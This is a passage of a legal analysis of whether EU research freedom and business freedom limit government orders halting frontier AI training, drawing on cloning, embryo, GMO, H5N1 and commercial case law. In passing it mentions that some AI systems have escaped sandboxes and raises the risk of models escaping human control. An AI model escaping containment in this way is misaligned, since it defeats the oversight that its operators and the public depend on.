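### Academic freedom in Strasbourg and in Germany

The Strasbourg court protects academics under Article 10, and its leading cases are about speech rather than experiments. In *Sorguç v Turkey* (2009), a professor had to pay damages after he distributed a conference paper criticising how universities chose assistant professors. In *Mustafa Erdoğan and Others v Turkey* (2014), a law professor had criticised Constitutional Court judges harshly in a journal over their decision to dissolve a political party. In *Kharlamov v Russia* (2015), a physics professor had questioned whether his university had elected its senate properly. All three professors won in Strasbourg.

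In *Hertel v Switzerland* (1998), Swiss courts had banned a retired scientist who did research privately from declaring that microwaved food was a danger to health. The Strasbourg court found a violation of his freedom of expression, because the ban partly censored his work and kept him out of a public debate. He won this protection without holding a university post, but the ban had restricted only what he could tell people about his results, not how he obtained them.

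In *Gillberg v Sweden* (2012), however, the Strasbourg court held that Article 10 did not protect a professor's refusal to release his files on a study of children with attention disorders. Swedish courts had given two other people a right to see the files. The files belonged to his university, and the two people had their own interest in receiving the information.

A developer in the United Kingdom, where the Charter no longer applies, would have to argue that an order against training restricts expression. It could cite *Autronic v Switzerland* (1990), in which a company relied on Article 10 to receive satellite television signals and the court held that the article also covers the technical means of communication. A British court would probably find this argument strained, because an order against training would still leave the developer free to publish whatever it already knows. Researchers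 would have a stronger case if the order also forbade them to discuss their methods.

German law protects research more strongly. Article 5(3) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, guarantees the freedom of art, science, research and teaching. The limits on free expression in Article 5(2) do not apply to these freedoms, so Parliament can restrict research only to protect another constitutional value, such as life or health. Eurac Research notes that Article 5(3) also requires loyalty to the constitution, but only in teaching. The Federal Constitutional Court held in 1973 that science covers every serious, planned attempt to find the truth.

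A halting order to prevent mass casualties would easily meet the German condition, because the state has a constitutional duty to protect life. An order meant only to help European companies catch up would probably fail it. The stronger wording therefore limits the reasons a government can give for stopping a project, but the government can still stop a dangerous one.

German law also matters outside Germany because Article 52(4) of the Charter requires courts to interpret Charter rights in harmony with the constitutional traditions that the member states share. *Academic Freedom Monitor 2024*, a study for the European Parliament, compares these traditions (Kosta and Ceran, 2025). The German, Greek and Polish constitutions generally protect everyone who does scientific research, but those of Belgium, Ireland and the Netherlands have no explicit provision on it. The four countries that the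 study examines in detail (Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Poland) all recognise a duty not to interfere, but not all of them require the state to provide resources. A researcher could therefore use these traditions to contest a ban, but could hardly use them to demand time on a public supercomputer.

### The argument that training is research

A developer's argument needs five premises. The first is that Article 13 protects research based on the nature of the activity, regardless of who does it. The article's wording and the German definition both support this. Science Europe takes a similar view of data protection law in its *Position Statement Digital Omnibus* of 27 November 2026, which says that research should be defined by its nature and methods rather than by its expected contribution to innovation.

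The next premise is that systematic work to gain new knowledge counts as research. Under the OECD's Frascati Manual, the standard guide for research statistics, the work must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. EU legislation has no general definition of research in its binding articles, but the preamble to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) favours a broad reading that includes technological development and privately funded research.

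The EU may soon have a binding definition of scientific research. The Commission proposed adding one to the GDPR in November 2025, according to *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026). The proposed definition covers research that supports innovation, and it allows a commercial interest. But the work must add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in novel ways, aim to increase society's general knowledge and wellbeing, and meet the ethical standards of its field.

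Members of the European Parliament disagree about whether AI development counts as scientific research. Some amendments would confirm that developing, training and testing AI systems can qualify, while others, from the far left and the far right, would exclude AI development and training. Of the two members in charge of the file, Aura Salla follows the OECD's approach, whereas Marina Kaljurand would drop the reference to commercial interests and limit the definition of research to autonomous work in the public interest.

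Whatever definition of research lawmakers agree on will not settle the meaning of Article 13, because a regulation ranks below the Charter. A judge could still use the definition as evidence of what lawmakers ordinarily mean by research. If it expressly excluded AI training, the government would have a useful argument, although the exclusion might only show that lawmakers did not want to relax privacy rules for AI companies.

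The third premise is that frontier training fits this description of research. Developers fit curves to the results of their small preliminary experiments to predict how far the error will fall as they use more data and computing power. The main run tests that prediction. Even if the predicted average error is accurate, developers still have to test the model to find out exactly what it can do.

The argument also requires the freedom to cover carrying out research, not only thinking and publishing. A chemist who may write about reactions but may not carry any out has very little freedom of research. *Commission v Hungary* supports this broader reading with its references to action and infrastructure. So does the European Parliament's non-binding resolution *Promotion of the freedom of scientific research in the EU* (2024), in which the freedom includes the rights to define research questions,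 gather empirical material and use sound scientific methods.

Freedom of scientific research protects companies' training of frontier models only if companies can claim the right. Article 13 of the Charter does not exclude them, and they can already rely on other Charter rights, such as property. But European institutions have hesitated to say that Article 13 covers companies. In its note on the planned research law, the Council of the European Union includes private-sector research only as a possibility.

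If all five premises hold, a halting order limits the freedom Article 13 protects. The order may still be lawful, but the authority has to justify it. The third premise is the weakest, because "training" covers everything from an experiment with an unknown outcome to the routine production of a slightly improved chatbot.

### Three objections

It makes more sense to judge whether frontier training is research by whether it is meant to answer an open question than by whether the company hopes to profit. One objection is that frontier training is product development, because companies choose what to train according to what they can sell and much of the work is engineering. But a pharmaceutical company that tests a new drug also hopes to make money from it, and few people would deny that the trial is research.

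On that approach, the objection applies to some of the work. A company that repeats a known training method on newer data to give its customers up-to-date answers has a new product but has learned hardly anything. If it instead tests whether a new architecture can learn from a tenth of the usual data, it is doing research even if it later sells the model. A single training run can serve both purposes, and a court may be reluctant to divide it up.

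Kosta lists the commercialisation of science among the questions that scholars have not examined enough, and points out that Article 13 may be hard to reconcile with treating science mainly as a tool for economic or political ends. This is a problem for developers who argue that Europe must allow frontier training to stay competitive. Competitiveness may be a good reason not to order a halt, but it does little to show that training deserves the special protection given to science.

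Another objection is that companies keep their methods and results secret, so outsiders cannot check the findings and the work adds little to shared knowledge. Yet scientists routinely keep their work confidential before publication. The European Parliament's 2024 resolution recognises that researchers may keep data confidential for legitimate purposes, and that research freedom must be balanced against competitive advantages and intellectual property. The Frascati Manual also accepts industrial research that stays inside the company, as long as the company records it so that its other researchers can use it.

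Secrecy has more effect on how much protection the work deserves. Kosta distinguishes three common justifications for academic freedom, which are that it helps to discover truth, supports democracy and respects researchers' autonomy. A secret training run may lead to the discovery of something true, but it gives citizens no information to help them judge their government. A company's claim to personal autonomy is also weaker than a scientist's. The court could reasonably accept that the run is research and still give it less weight than a study whose results everyone can use. Even to get that limited protection, the company would have to tell the judges what it was investigating.

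The most serious objection is that Article 13 protects inquiry and publication more than costly or dangerous experiments. The official explanations derive the right from freedom of thought and expression, and the Strasbourg cases are almost all about speech. A physicist's freedom of research, for example, would not justify exposing her neighbours to radiation.

Courts can hold that freedom of scientific research does not cover dangerous experiments, or they can accept that it does and then ask whether a restriction is justified. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took the first approach to art in 1984, when the Swiss graffiti artist Harald Naegeli claimed artistic freedom for figures he had sprayed on other people's buildings. The court held that artistic freedom does not extend to using or damaging someone else's property without permission.

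By analogy, Article 13 would not protect a developer that deliberately let its model break into another company's computers as an experiment. Training a model in a closed data centre is different, because it need not intrude on anyone. The danger is in what may happen later, and people disagree about how likely that is. If an alleged danger were enough to take the work outside Article 13, the authority could defeat the right by making the allegation, and no judge would check it under that article. It is safer to treat danger as a possible justification for limiting the right. The Council's note takes this approach. It lists security and dual use (civilian work with possible military applications) as legitimate limits, but warns against using them as a pretext to suppress particular views.

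### Four projects

The arguments are much stronger for some kinds of AI work than for others. A doctoral student who studies interpretability, meaning how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour, has the clearest claim. Suppose she runs 100 million tokens through a published model with seven billion weights. Running a model, as opposed to training it, takes roughly two operations per weight per token, so her experiment needs about 2 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10⁸, or 1.4 × 10¹⁸, operations. The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ is about seven million times higher.

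Both sentences of Article 13 protect an academic who studies a frontier model, and a well-drafted general suspension would not affect her. A permanent ban could affect her if it criminalized possession of the model or required the destruction of all copies. Researchers who want to find out whether frontier models are dangerous would then lose the chance to examine the best evidence. They could argue quite persuasively that a ban should exempt their work, at least in secure facilities.

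A university that trains its own model can also rely on both sentences and on the institutional protection from *Commission v Hungary*. It would seldom reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations on its own equipment. With 1,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it could do about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, less than a third of the threshold. At the same speed per chip, JUPITER, a German supercomputer with about 24,000 chips, would pass the threshold in around twelve days.

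The court would almost certainly treat a suspension that stopped that run as a limit on research. The university could point out that it planned to publish the design, the data and the failures. But a dangerous capability is just as dangerous when a university discovers it, and releasing the weights would let others use it. The public value of the research strengthens the university's claim but does not entitle it to an automatic exemption.

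The outcome is much less certain for a company's secret pretraining run, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The company's best argument would probably be that the run is the last in a series of experiments. It could use internal documents to show which hypotheses the run would test and what the researchers did not yet know. Its claim to be doing research would look fairly weak if those documents contained only a release date and a sales forecast.

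Claims by the company's scientists would be slightly awkward, because their employer already decides what they investigate and may stop a project over its cost. The order therefore restricts the company's research agenda at least as much as any individual's choice of question. The employer's control does not give the state the same power, since Article 13 limits public authorities rather than ordinary management decisions.

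A court may well avoid deciding whether the training run is research. The company can invoke its freedom to conduct a business and its right to property either way, and judges often assume that a right applies and go straight to whether the restriction is justified. If the court does decide, it will probably accept that at least the experimental parts of the run fall within Article 13. The company's commercial aims and secrecy would then weaken its claim but not defeat it.

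The hardest case is research by AI agents that choose experiments, write the code and interpret the results with little human direction. The agents themselves have no Charter rights, because EU law gives rights to people and legal entities such as companies. Their developer could argue that the first sentence of Article 13 protects "scientific research" without mentioning a human researcher, and that the agents may discover as much as people would.

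The case for protecting research done with AI agents depends largely on what people contribute. A biologist who designs an experiment and has a robot fill the test tubes is still doing research, and an agent that runs a researcher's code is likewise a tool. Suppose instead that a manager tells 10,000 agents to "make the next model better" and returns a month later. The agents choose the questions and methods, and the manager learns the results only if the agents report them. The work may still produce knowledge, but protecting it does much less for human autonomy or public debate.

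A rule requiring human approval before each important stage, like the one behind the ControlAI draft's automated research offence, would limit researchers' choice of method, but they could still pursue the same question more slowly. The developer would have to explain why it needs the agents to work unsupervised, and speed may not be a strong justification when the authority is concerned that events are moving too fast for people to intervene.

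### New scholarship and the European Research Area Act

Academic interest in Article 13 has grown since the Hungarian case. Verfassungsblog published a book of essays, *Mapping Article 13*, in January 2026, after an online symposium the previous October. Kosta's introduction lists research security, economic growth, open access and commercialisation among the issues scholars need to examine, but not AI training. Roberts Lyer argues for treating academic freedom as a right in itself rather than as a by-product of security policy. On her approach, an authority would have to consider research freedom while designing an order to halt AI development, instead of adding an exemption for universities at the end.

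Legislation may clarify the right before the courts do. On 2 December 2026, the European Commission proposed a European Research Area (ERA) Act, a regulation to help researchers and knowledge move freely across the EU. The Commission's *ERA ACT* describes minimum standards of research freedom, with rights for researchers and corresponding duties for public research organisations and public authorities. In March, the European Parliament's *Upcoming European Research Area (ERA) Act* (2026) had asked for a separate law on research freedom with its own legal basis, but the Commission put the minimum standards in the ERA Act.

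Maassen and Palmowski (2026) explain in *The EU’s ERA Act will protect research freedom* that researchers would be free to choose their questions and methods, though they would have no right to funding for every project. They could also draw conclusions that the authorities dislike and, subject to lawful agreements with funders, decide how and when to publish. Public authorities could not require political or ideological approval of research questions, and could restrict the autonomy of research institutions only where the public interest made it necessary.

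A developer might argue that a compute threshold violates the freedom to choose methods. The rule against political approval would help the developer less, because a threshold applies regardless of what the researcher wants to find out. That rule would be more useful against a government that let favoured laboratories continue but stopped critics from testing the government's own AI systems.

It also matters whether the final Act covers company scientists. The duties on public research organisations would not apply to a private AI laboratory, but the public authority that orders a halt would have duties under the Act. The laboratory's employees could therefore benefit if the Act's definition of a researcher includes them. The European Parliament's 2024 resolution favoured a broad definition.

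Even if the ERA Act protected research freedom broadly, it would constrain national governments more than the EU itself. A member state could not override an EU regulation with a national ban, but the EU legislature could make an exception to the Act in a later regulation on frontier models. That regulation would still have to comply with Article 13, which ordinary legislation cannot change.

The proposal has no legal force until the European Parliament and the Council agree on a text. EU-LIFE's *ERA Act proposal*, a response from an alliance of research institutes dated 4 December 2026, notes that the two institutions can now begin discussing it. Until it becomes law, a developer that wants to rely on research freedom has to base its case on Article 13 and any applicable national constitution.

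## How European law has treated earlier limits on research

European authorities have restricted dangerous or morally objectionable research for decades, mostly in biology. The restrictions range from a ban on cloning people to a demand that a virologist get an export licence for a manuscript. Courts have usually accepted these restrictions, but none of the restrictions stopped anything as broad as frontier AI development.

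### Human cloning and embryos

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. They had replaced the nucleus of an egg with one from an adult sheep's cell and implanted the resulting embryo in another sheep. Dolly was the only live lamb from 277 such eggs. Less than a year later, the Council of Europe opened for signature a protocol that bans any attempt to create a human being genetically identical to another.

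The protocol supplements the Oviedo Convention of 1997, a treaty on human rights and biomedicine. Article 15 of the treaty lets scientists carry out research in biology and medicine freely, subject to the rules that protect human beings. Article 18 forbids the creation of human embryos for research, but lets each state decide whether scientists may study embryos left over from fertility treatment. The treaty binds only the states that ratified it, and Germany and the United Kingdom never signed. European states could not agree on much more. They drafted a further protocol on the embryo and the foetus but never adopted it (Zannoni, 2021).

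Article 3(2) of the Charter also prohibits the reproductive cloning of human beings. The ban applies to an aim rather than a technique. Scientists can use the same technique to make embryos for stem-cell research without implanting them, which the Charter neither authorises nor prohibits, according to its official explanations. Laboratories can easily tell whether they are complying, because implanting a cloned embryo is a deliberate act.

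The ban is based mainly on human dignity. The protocol's preamble condemns the deliberate creation of genetically identical people because it treats human beings as instruments. Safety was also a good reason for the ban in 1998, because many attempts had failed before Dolly, but the ban would apply even to a perfectly safe technique.

The Charter says research is "free of constraint", yet it forbids one research aim outright, the reproductive cloning of human beings. A government could cite this in defence of a permanent ban on frontier AI. The Charter contains no such exception for AI, however, so an AI ban would have to satisfy Article 52(1) like any other restriction. The cloning precedent fits the ControlAI draft somewhat better, since the draft targets the aim of building a superintelligence. But a company may do much the same training whether or not it has that aim, and AI development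 has no obvious step that corresponds to implanting an embryo.

EU law also limits what researchers can earn from work on human embryos. In *Brüstle* (2011), the Court of Justice held that a German scientist could not patent a method of making nerve cells if it required destroying human embryos. The Court noted that the patent directive it was interpreting did not regulate the research itself.

### Parrillo v Italy

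The European Court of Human Rights' leading judgment on embryo research, *Case of Parrillo v. Italy* (2015), concerned five embryos that a clinic in Rome froze in 2002 during fertility treatment for Adelina Parrillo and her partner. He died in a bomb attack in November 2003 while reporting on the war in Iraq, and she decided to donate the embryos to stem-cell research. But in 2004 Italy made experiments on human embryos a crime, except for research to protect the embryo's own health. According to the judgment, offenders faced two to six years in prison and a fine of €50,000 to €150,000. The clinic's director refused to release the embryos.

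Parrillo relied on her rights to private life, property and freedom of expression, which she said included scientific research. The court declared the expression complaint inadmissible in 2013, two years before the Grand Chamber ruled. The judgment is therefore about a donor's rights over her embryos, and a scientist prosecuted under the same law could still make different arguments.

She lost her private-life claim by 16 votes to 1, according to Halsbury's Law Exchange's *Donating embryos for medical research* (2015). The Grand Chamber accepted that the choice concerned an intimate part of her life but gave Italy a wide margin of appreciation, the latitude that the court leaves to national authorities. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) reports that it did so because the case raised sensitive moral or ethical issues and there was no European consensus. Of the forty states on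 which the court had information, seventeen took a permissive approach to embryo research.

Parrillo also argued that Italian law was inconsistent because it let scientists work with imported stem cells, which foreign laboratories had obtained by destroying embryos. The court was not persuaded, but the ban did still allow some research in the field.

On property, the court held that human embryos cannot be reduced to "possessions", because the property article covers economic and financial interests. It therefore did not have to consider whether the ban was a proportionate interference with property. This reasoning would hardly help a government that destroys model weights, since companies develop them as commercial assets and sell access to them.

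*Parrillo* helps a government defend a halt to AI development because the Strasbourg court accepted a criminal ban on research that many other democracies allow. But the court gave Italy a wide margin of appreciation because Europeans disagree about the moral status of an embryo. The disagreement about frontier AI is mostly about facts, such as how likely a model is to escape human control, and a court can ask for evidence about those. A government that wanted the same latitude would need another basis for it, probably national security.

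### Genetic engineering in Germany

In November 1989 a German court, the Higher Administrative Court of Hesse, blocked a plant where the chemical company Hoechst planned to make human insulin with genetically modified bacteria, a technology whose dangers were unknown. It reasoned that the state must protect life and health, so nobody could operate such a plant until Parliament expressly allowed the technology. Lawyers criticised this heavily, because people are normally free to do whatever the law does not forbid. Parliament passed the Genetic Engineering Act the next year. The decision is probably the closest a European court has come to halting a technology, but it concerned industrial production rather than research, and its effect was brief.

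In the more authoritative case, the state government of Saxony-Anhalt asked the Federal Constitutional Court (2010) to strike down later, stricter rules on genetically modified organisms. Anyone who released such an organism for an experiment had to notify a federal register at least three working days in advance. Farmers who grew an approved modified crop had to give three months' notice. The register published each field's location online. Users also had to take precautions against the organisms spreading, and neighbours could claim compensation for substantial interference with their harvests.

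Saxony-Anhalt argued that these rules would deter research. If pollen from an authorised university trial drifted into a neighbour's maize, the neighbour could need an authorisation to sell the maize, and could then claim compensation from the university. Saxony-Anhalt said this risk would make open-air experiments much harder, if not impossible. It also warned that publishing the locations of the crops would help activists destroy them.

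The court upheld every rule. It held that Parliament had a particular duty of care, partly out of responsibility for future generations, because science had not settled the long-term consequences of genetic engineering. The authorities could intervene before there was a specific danger, which is earlier than ordinary police law allows. Approving a modified crop involves a forecast, and the court accepted that unforeseen harm might appear later. Parliament also had broad discretion because scientists and the public were still debating the technology.

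On research, however, the court mostly considered how light a burden the register imposed. It found that the duty to notify limited the freedom of research but did "not carry great weight". It treated vandalism as a matter for the police and the criminal law, and noted that activists had obstructed research trials before the register existed.

The judgment strongly supports a law that makes developers register large training runs and take precautions. Its support for a suspension is more limited, because a scientist can carry out an experiment three days after notifying the register, while a suspended developer has to wait at least 90 days. The principle that Parliament may act before the science is settled applies to both measures. But the court approved the Act's rules partly because they were mild, and one of the Act's stated purposes was to provide a legal framework for research, which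 could not be the purpose of a permanent ban.

### The bird-flu experiments

Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, wanted to know whether the H5N1 bird-flu virus could evolve to spread through the air between people. More than half of the people with confirmed infections had died, but they had caught the virus from birds. With American funding, his team altered the virus's genes and then passed it from ferret to ferret until it could spread through the air. Researchers use ferrets because their airways resemble those of humans.

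Fouchier announced the result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. In a letter published in the Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), the Dutch health minister told parliament that the team had shown it was relatively easy to change the virus while keeping it highly pathogenic. An American advisory board first recommended leaving out details of the method, because terrorists might copy it. In March 2012 the board accepted a revised paper, though a third of its members still opposed publication.

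Some Dutch officials wanted to block the paper but had no specific law for doing so, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). The government turned to Regulation 428/2009, the EU's export rules for dual-use items, which listed the virus and covered technical information as well as goods. Sending the manuscript to *Science*, an American journal, could therefore count as an export. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and Eu Export Regulations*, reports that exporting without a licence carried up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000.

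Fouchier applied under protest. The government granted the licence on 27 April 2012, and *Science* published the paper in June. The medical centre still went to court, because it wanted a ruling that researchers did not need a licence to publish.

It relied on two exemptions in the regulation, for information already in the public domain and for basic scientific research. On 20 September 2013 the district court in Haarlem rejected both. It interpreted the exemptions narrowly because the regulation's priority was to stop weapons from spreading. The court found that the first exemption did not apply because the team had identified the particular mutations that made the virus airborne, even if its methods were familiar. It saw *Science*'s interest as a sign that this was new. The court also found that making an airborne virus was a practical goal, so the work was not basic research. It added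 that researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic research, because this would undermine states' duty under a United Nations Security Council resolution to prevent the spread of biological weapons. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that the ruling meant similar studies would also need a permit.

The appeal court in Amsterdam annulled this judgment on a procedural ground in mid-2015 (published accounts give three different dates). It held that the medical centre no longer had a legal interest in the case, because it had received the licence it applied for and had suffered no damage that a court needed to remedy. The government therefore should not have considered the centre's objection, and the district court should not have ruled on the merits. The appeal court did not decide whether the research was basic or whether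 the government could demand a licence.

Both sides could draw some support from the ruling. Edith Schippers, the health minister, told parliament in *Vragen van het lid Ziengs (VVD)* (Ziengs and Schippers, 2015) that it left the system of export controls in place and that requiring a licence did not amount to banning publication. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher who had read both rulings, told Arms Control Law that a scientist could still take the question to court, either before applying for a licence or after being refused one. The Haarlem judgment shows how one court reasoned, but it is no longer binding.

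The outcome suggests that an AI developer that asks for and gets an exemption from a suspension may no longer be able to challenge the suspension itself. The developer would also have to describe a training run the same way to judges and to investors. Van der Bruggen noted that Fouchier called the research fundamental in the legal dispute but said elsewhere that it was meant to help prevent bird flu or find vaccines.

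Enemark criticises the export rules for leaving the government a choice between censorship and full publication. He proposes a third option, a permit to send the findings only to named scientists who need them. Fouchier had estimated that about 1,000 experts could receive the details. A court reviewing a halting order could similarly ask whether the authority could have let some of the work continue in a secure facility, with access for a few named researchers.

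### Pauses in virus research

The Dutch dispute was about publishing an experiment that Fouchier had already done, but two other measures stopped experiments themselves. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to suspend this type of work for 60 days, and the pause lasted until January 2013. In October 2014 the White House suspended new grants for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. *Gain-of-Function Debate* (van der Bruggen, 2015) lists the laboratory accidents that preceded the suspension, including a shipment of live anthrax and the discovery of forgotten smallpox samples. The American government lifted the funding pause in December 2017.

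These pauses resemble a temporary general suspension more closely than any of the European court cases do, because they covered a whole type of experiment for a limited time. Both lasted much longer than 90 days, but one was voluntary and the other withheld public money. Since scientists generally have no right to a grant, a government can stop funding a project much more easily than it can forbid one. Schippers took this view of the American conditions, which affected Dutch laboratories, saying that institutions had to keep to their agreements with funders but that bird-flu research paid for by the Netherlands would continue. A European government cannot halt commercial AI by withholding public money, because the companies raise their own.

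### Research security today

Regulation (EU) 2021/821 replaced the export rules that the Dutch government applied to Fouchier, but it keeps the exemption for basic research. The exemption covers work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and not primarily aimed at a practical goal. An academic study of how models represent language would probably qualify, while a training run for a commercial product probably would not.

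The exemption has limited relevance to a halting order because it only determines when scientists can send technical information abroad without a licence. A company that trains a model in Finland and keeps it there exports nothing. Work that fails the exemption's test may still be scientific research under Article 13 of the Charter, and passing the test does not exempt work from other safety laws.

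Newer rules are meant to keep sensitive knowledge away from hostile states. In May 2024 the Council of the European Union adopted a non-binding recommendation on research security. The draft, as Raffaela Kunz describes it in Verfassungsblog's *As Open as Necessary?* (2025), names AI among four critical technologies. Under it, funders should examine risky projects, and laboratories should separate sensitive work from the rest. The Netherlands has gone further with a bill to screen researchers and master's students who would work with "sensitive knowledge". The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences considers the bill a limit on academic freedom, and ten research institutions warned that it would harm the country's research climate.

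Kunz accepts that protecting research from espionage and misuse is a legitimate aim. She argues that screening and limits on collaboration must still meet the strict requirements of necessity and proportionality in Article 52 of the Charter, and that universities must have a decisive role in designing them. She also worries that governments will gradually come to value research only for its economic and strategic benefits. A halt on AI development could have much the same effect if a government exempted only the projects it found useful.

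To keep nuclear knowledge from Iran, the Netherlands barred Iranian nationals from certain facilities and degree courses. The Dutch Supreme Court held this unlawful in 2012 because the state had not justified such a general distinction by nationality. An authority that stopped only Chinese-owned AI developers would risk the same objection. A decision based on evidence about how a particular developer secured its model would be much easier to defend.

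Screening is also one of the milder measures a developer could propose instead of a halt. It might be enough if the authority fears that a spy will steal the weights, but it does little to stop a model from escaping on its own.

### How far the precedents reach

The precedents differ in what they restrict and why, and each has a rough equivalent in AI.

| Precedent | What it restricts | Main reason | Did it stop a field? | Rough AI equivalent |
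|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on reproductive cloning | An aim | Dignity | Yes, a narrow one | A ban on trying to build a superintelligence |
| Italy's embryo law | A method | Respect for the embryo | Embryo experiments, but not all stem-cell work | A ban on one kind of training |
| German rules on modified organisms | How people use a method | Danger | No | Registration, precautions and liability for training runs |
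| H5N1 export licence | Publication | Danger | No | A licence to release weights or methods |
| Research-security rules | Access to knowledge and collaboration | Danger | No | Background checks on laboratory staff |

The severe restrictions on research rest on moral objections, while the European restrictions based on danger are fairly mild. An order to halt frontier AI would be as severe as the moral restrictions but would have to be justified by danger. No European court decision on research directly supports so severe a restriction on that ground, which weakens the government's case. The government could still win, because none of the courts said that danger could never justify a complete stop.

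A government might use the moral argument to claim that building a machine able to displace elected government violates human dignity, however careful the developer is. That argument might support a ban on deliberately building such a machine, but it is much less convincing for a ban on all frontier models, which people use to write software and translate letters.

The German judgment supports the power to act early, which helps justify a temporary general suspension, though a suspension restricts research far more than a register does. The H5N1 case is the nearest precedent for a single-developer stop order, since the authority examined and ruled on one team's work. But the decision took weeks, and the team got its licence. The precedents support a permanent ban with forfeiture least. Even the Italian law, under which scientists could face prison, allowed them to study imported cells.

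### Vöneky on research that could cause a catastrophe

Silja Vöneky, a professor of international law at the University of Freiburg, argues in *Human Rights and Legitimate Governance of Existential and Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018) that human rights should be the basis for governing technologies that could kill a large part of humanity. Freedom of research is one of those rights, so a state must properly justify limiting even very risky work. But states must also protect life and health, and they must apply the principle of proportionality to reconcile these duties with research freedom.

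This approach gives the government a stronger case than a general appeal to the public interest, because the people an accident might kill have rights too. The government also does not have to claim that AI research is immoral in itself.

Vöneky's argument gives less guidance on how likely a catastrophe has to be before a state may stop research. Two governments could accept it and still disagree about whether a one-in-a-thousand risk justifies stopping a training run. For the bird-flu work, researchers could at least estimate the risk from the history of laboratory infections. One estimate that Enemark cites put the chance of an accidental infection at nearly 20% over ten years. Some AI systems have escaped from sandboxes, but these incidents are little help in estimating the probability of a far worse event. The duty to protect life also leaves a state some choice of means, so the duty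 can support a halting order without requiring one.

In a 2014 report on biosecurity, the German Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament, recommended that the law require scientists to consult an expert commission before starting experiments whose results others could easily misuse. Vöneky was a member of the Council at the time. The Dutch academy had proposed a similar permanent board, but the Dutch government rejected the proposal in October 2014 because it thought its own offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that those offices were not independent. An independent commission for frontier AI could examine the evidence before an authority stopped a training run, and its report would give judges a better basis for a ruling than the authority's own assessment.

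## Freedom to conduct a business

A developer can rely on the freedom to conduct a business without proving that its training run is research. Article 16 of the Charter recognises this freedom "in accordance with Union law and national laws and practices". Most of the Charter's other freedoms have no such qualification, and under Article 13 scientific research is to be "free of constraint". Similar wording appears mainly among the Charter's social rights, such as collective bargaining, where ordinary legislation largely decides how much protection people get.

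In *Sky Österreich v ORF* (2013), the Court of Justice concluded from the wording of Article 16 that authorities may make "a broad range of interventions" in business in the public interest. The Court also interprets the freedom to conduct a business in light of its function in society, as it did before the Charter became binding. Legislators still cannot remove the freedom simply by passing a law, because Article 52(1) applies to it as it does to other Charter rights. But the Court gives them more latitude to restrict business than to restrict, for example, speech.

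The freedom has three parts: the freedom to pursue an economic or commercial activity, freedom of contract, and free competition. Freedom of contract includes choosing business partners and setting prices. In *Lidl* (2016), a case about price labels on poultry, the Court added that a business may freely use its economic, technical and financial resources, within the limits of its liability for its own acts.

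A halting order affects all three parts of this freedom. The developer has to stop an activity and leave its chips idle, and it may be unable to deliver a model that customers have already ordered. An order against a single developer also lets its competitors pull ahead. A general suspension formally treats competitors alike, but it favours a company that finished a large training run the week before. Developers should be able to show fairly easily that an order limits their freedom, so the dispute will be about whether the authority can justify the limit.

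### Free football clips

Sky Österreich had bought exclusive rights to show Europa League football in Austria for three seasons. It said the licence and production cost it several million euros a year. An EU directive required it to let other broadcasters use short extracts in news programmes, and to charge them no more than the extra cost of giving them access to its satellite signal. The public broadcaster ORF had agreed to pay Sky €700 a minute, but under the directive it owed nothing because the extra cost was zero.

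The Court of Justice upheld the directive. Sky could still broadcast the matches and sell the rights to others, so the core of its freedom was intact. The Court considered a milder rule, under which broadcasters would contribute to the price of the rights, but found that this might deter some from using the extracts. The legislature had also kept the restriction small by limiting extracts to 90 seconds, requiring them to name their source and allowing them only in general news programmes.

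The constitutional courts of Germany and Austria had taken the opposite view of free extracts, a contrast that the annotation *The freedom to conduct a business and the right to receive information* calls remarkable. A German developer might therefore do better under the German constitution if an order to halt development is purely national, but it would have to rely on the Charter against an EU order.

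*Sky Österreich* is a poor guide to severe restrictions, because Sky lost only some licence fees, whereas a developer under a halting order loses months of its main work. The judgment is more useful for its method, since the Court examined closely what the company could still do and how narrowly the legislature had drawn the rule.

### The Greek cement works

The Greek cement company AGET Iraklis, whose main shareholder was the French group Lafarge, decided in 2013 to close its plant in Chalkida, which employed 236 people. Greek law let the labour minister block collective dismissals after considering the labour market, the company's situation and the interests of the national economy. The minister refused permission, and the company went to court.

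In *AGET Iraklis* (2016), the Court of Justice accepted that a state may empower an authority to oppose mass dismissals, though it ruled against the Greek version of this power. Such a power does not affect the essence of business freedom, because it regulates an employer's ability to dismiss workers without excluding it altogether.

The interests of the national economy were not an acceptable criterion, because purely economic aims cannot justify a restriction on free movement. The other two criteria could serve the protection of workers, which is a legitimate aim, but they were so general that employers could not tell when the minister might use the power. A right to go to court did not solve this, because judges had no precise standard to apply either. Greece's unemployment rate of nearly 27% did not change the result.

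A law that let a minister halt AI training "where technological developments so require" would have the same defect. A better law would set a compute threshold and list the events that trigger the power, such as a model's escape from a sandbox or a failed security inspection. Nobody can list every dangerous capability in advance, so the law could probably keep a general clause for unforeseen dangers if it required the authority to identify what it had observed and explain why the listed triggers did not cover it. *AGET Iraklis* requires "objective, verifiable conditions", and a judge can verify a test result even when experts disagree about what it means.

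A member state that copied clause 29 of the ControlAI draft might have trouble reconciling it with the freedom to conduct a business. The clause applies when a system's capabilities are "approaching" a level that endangers national security, and it would be hard to say objectively when a system starts approaching that level.

The judgment also affects which reasons a government can give. A national halt meant to give European companies time to catch up with American ones would probably fail in court because its aim is economic. A halt meant to protect workers from sudden automation has a better chance, because the Court accepts protecting workers and reducing unemployment as legitimate aims. The government would still have to show that stopping a training run helps those workers.

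### An Iranian bank's telephone lines

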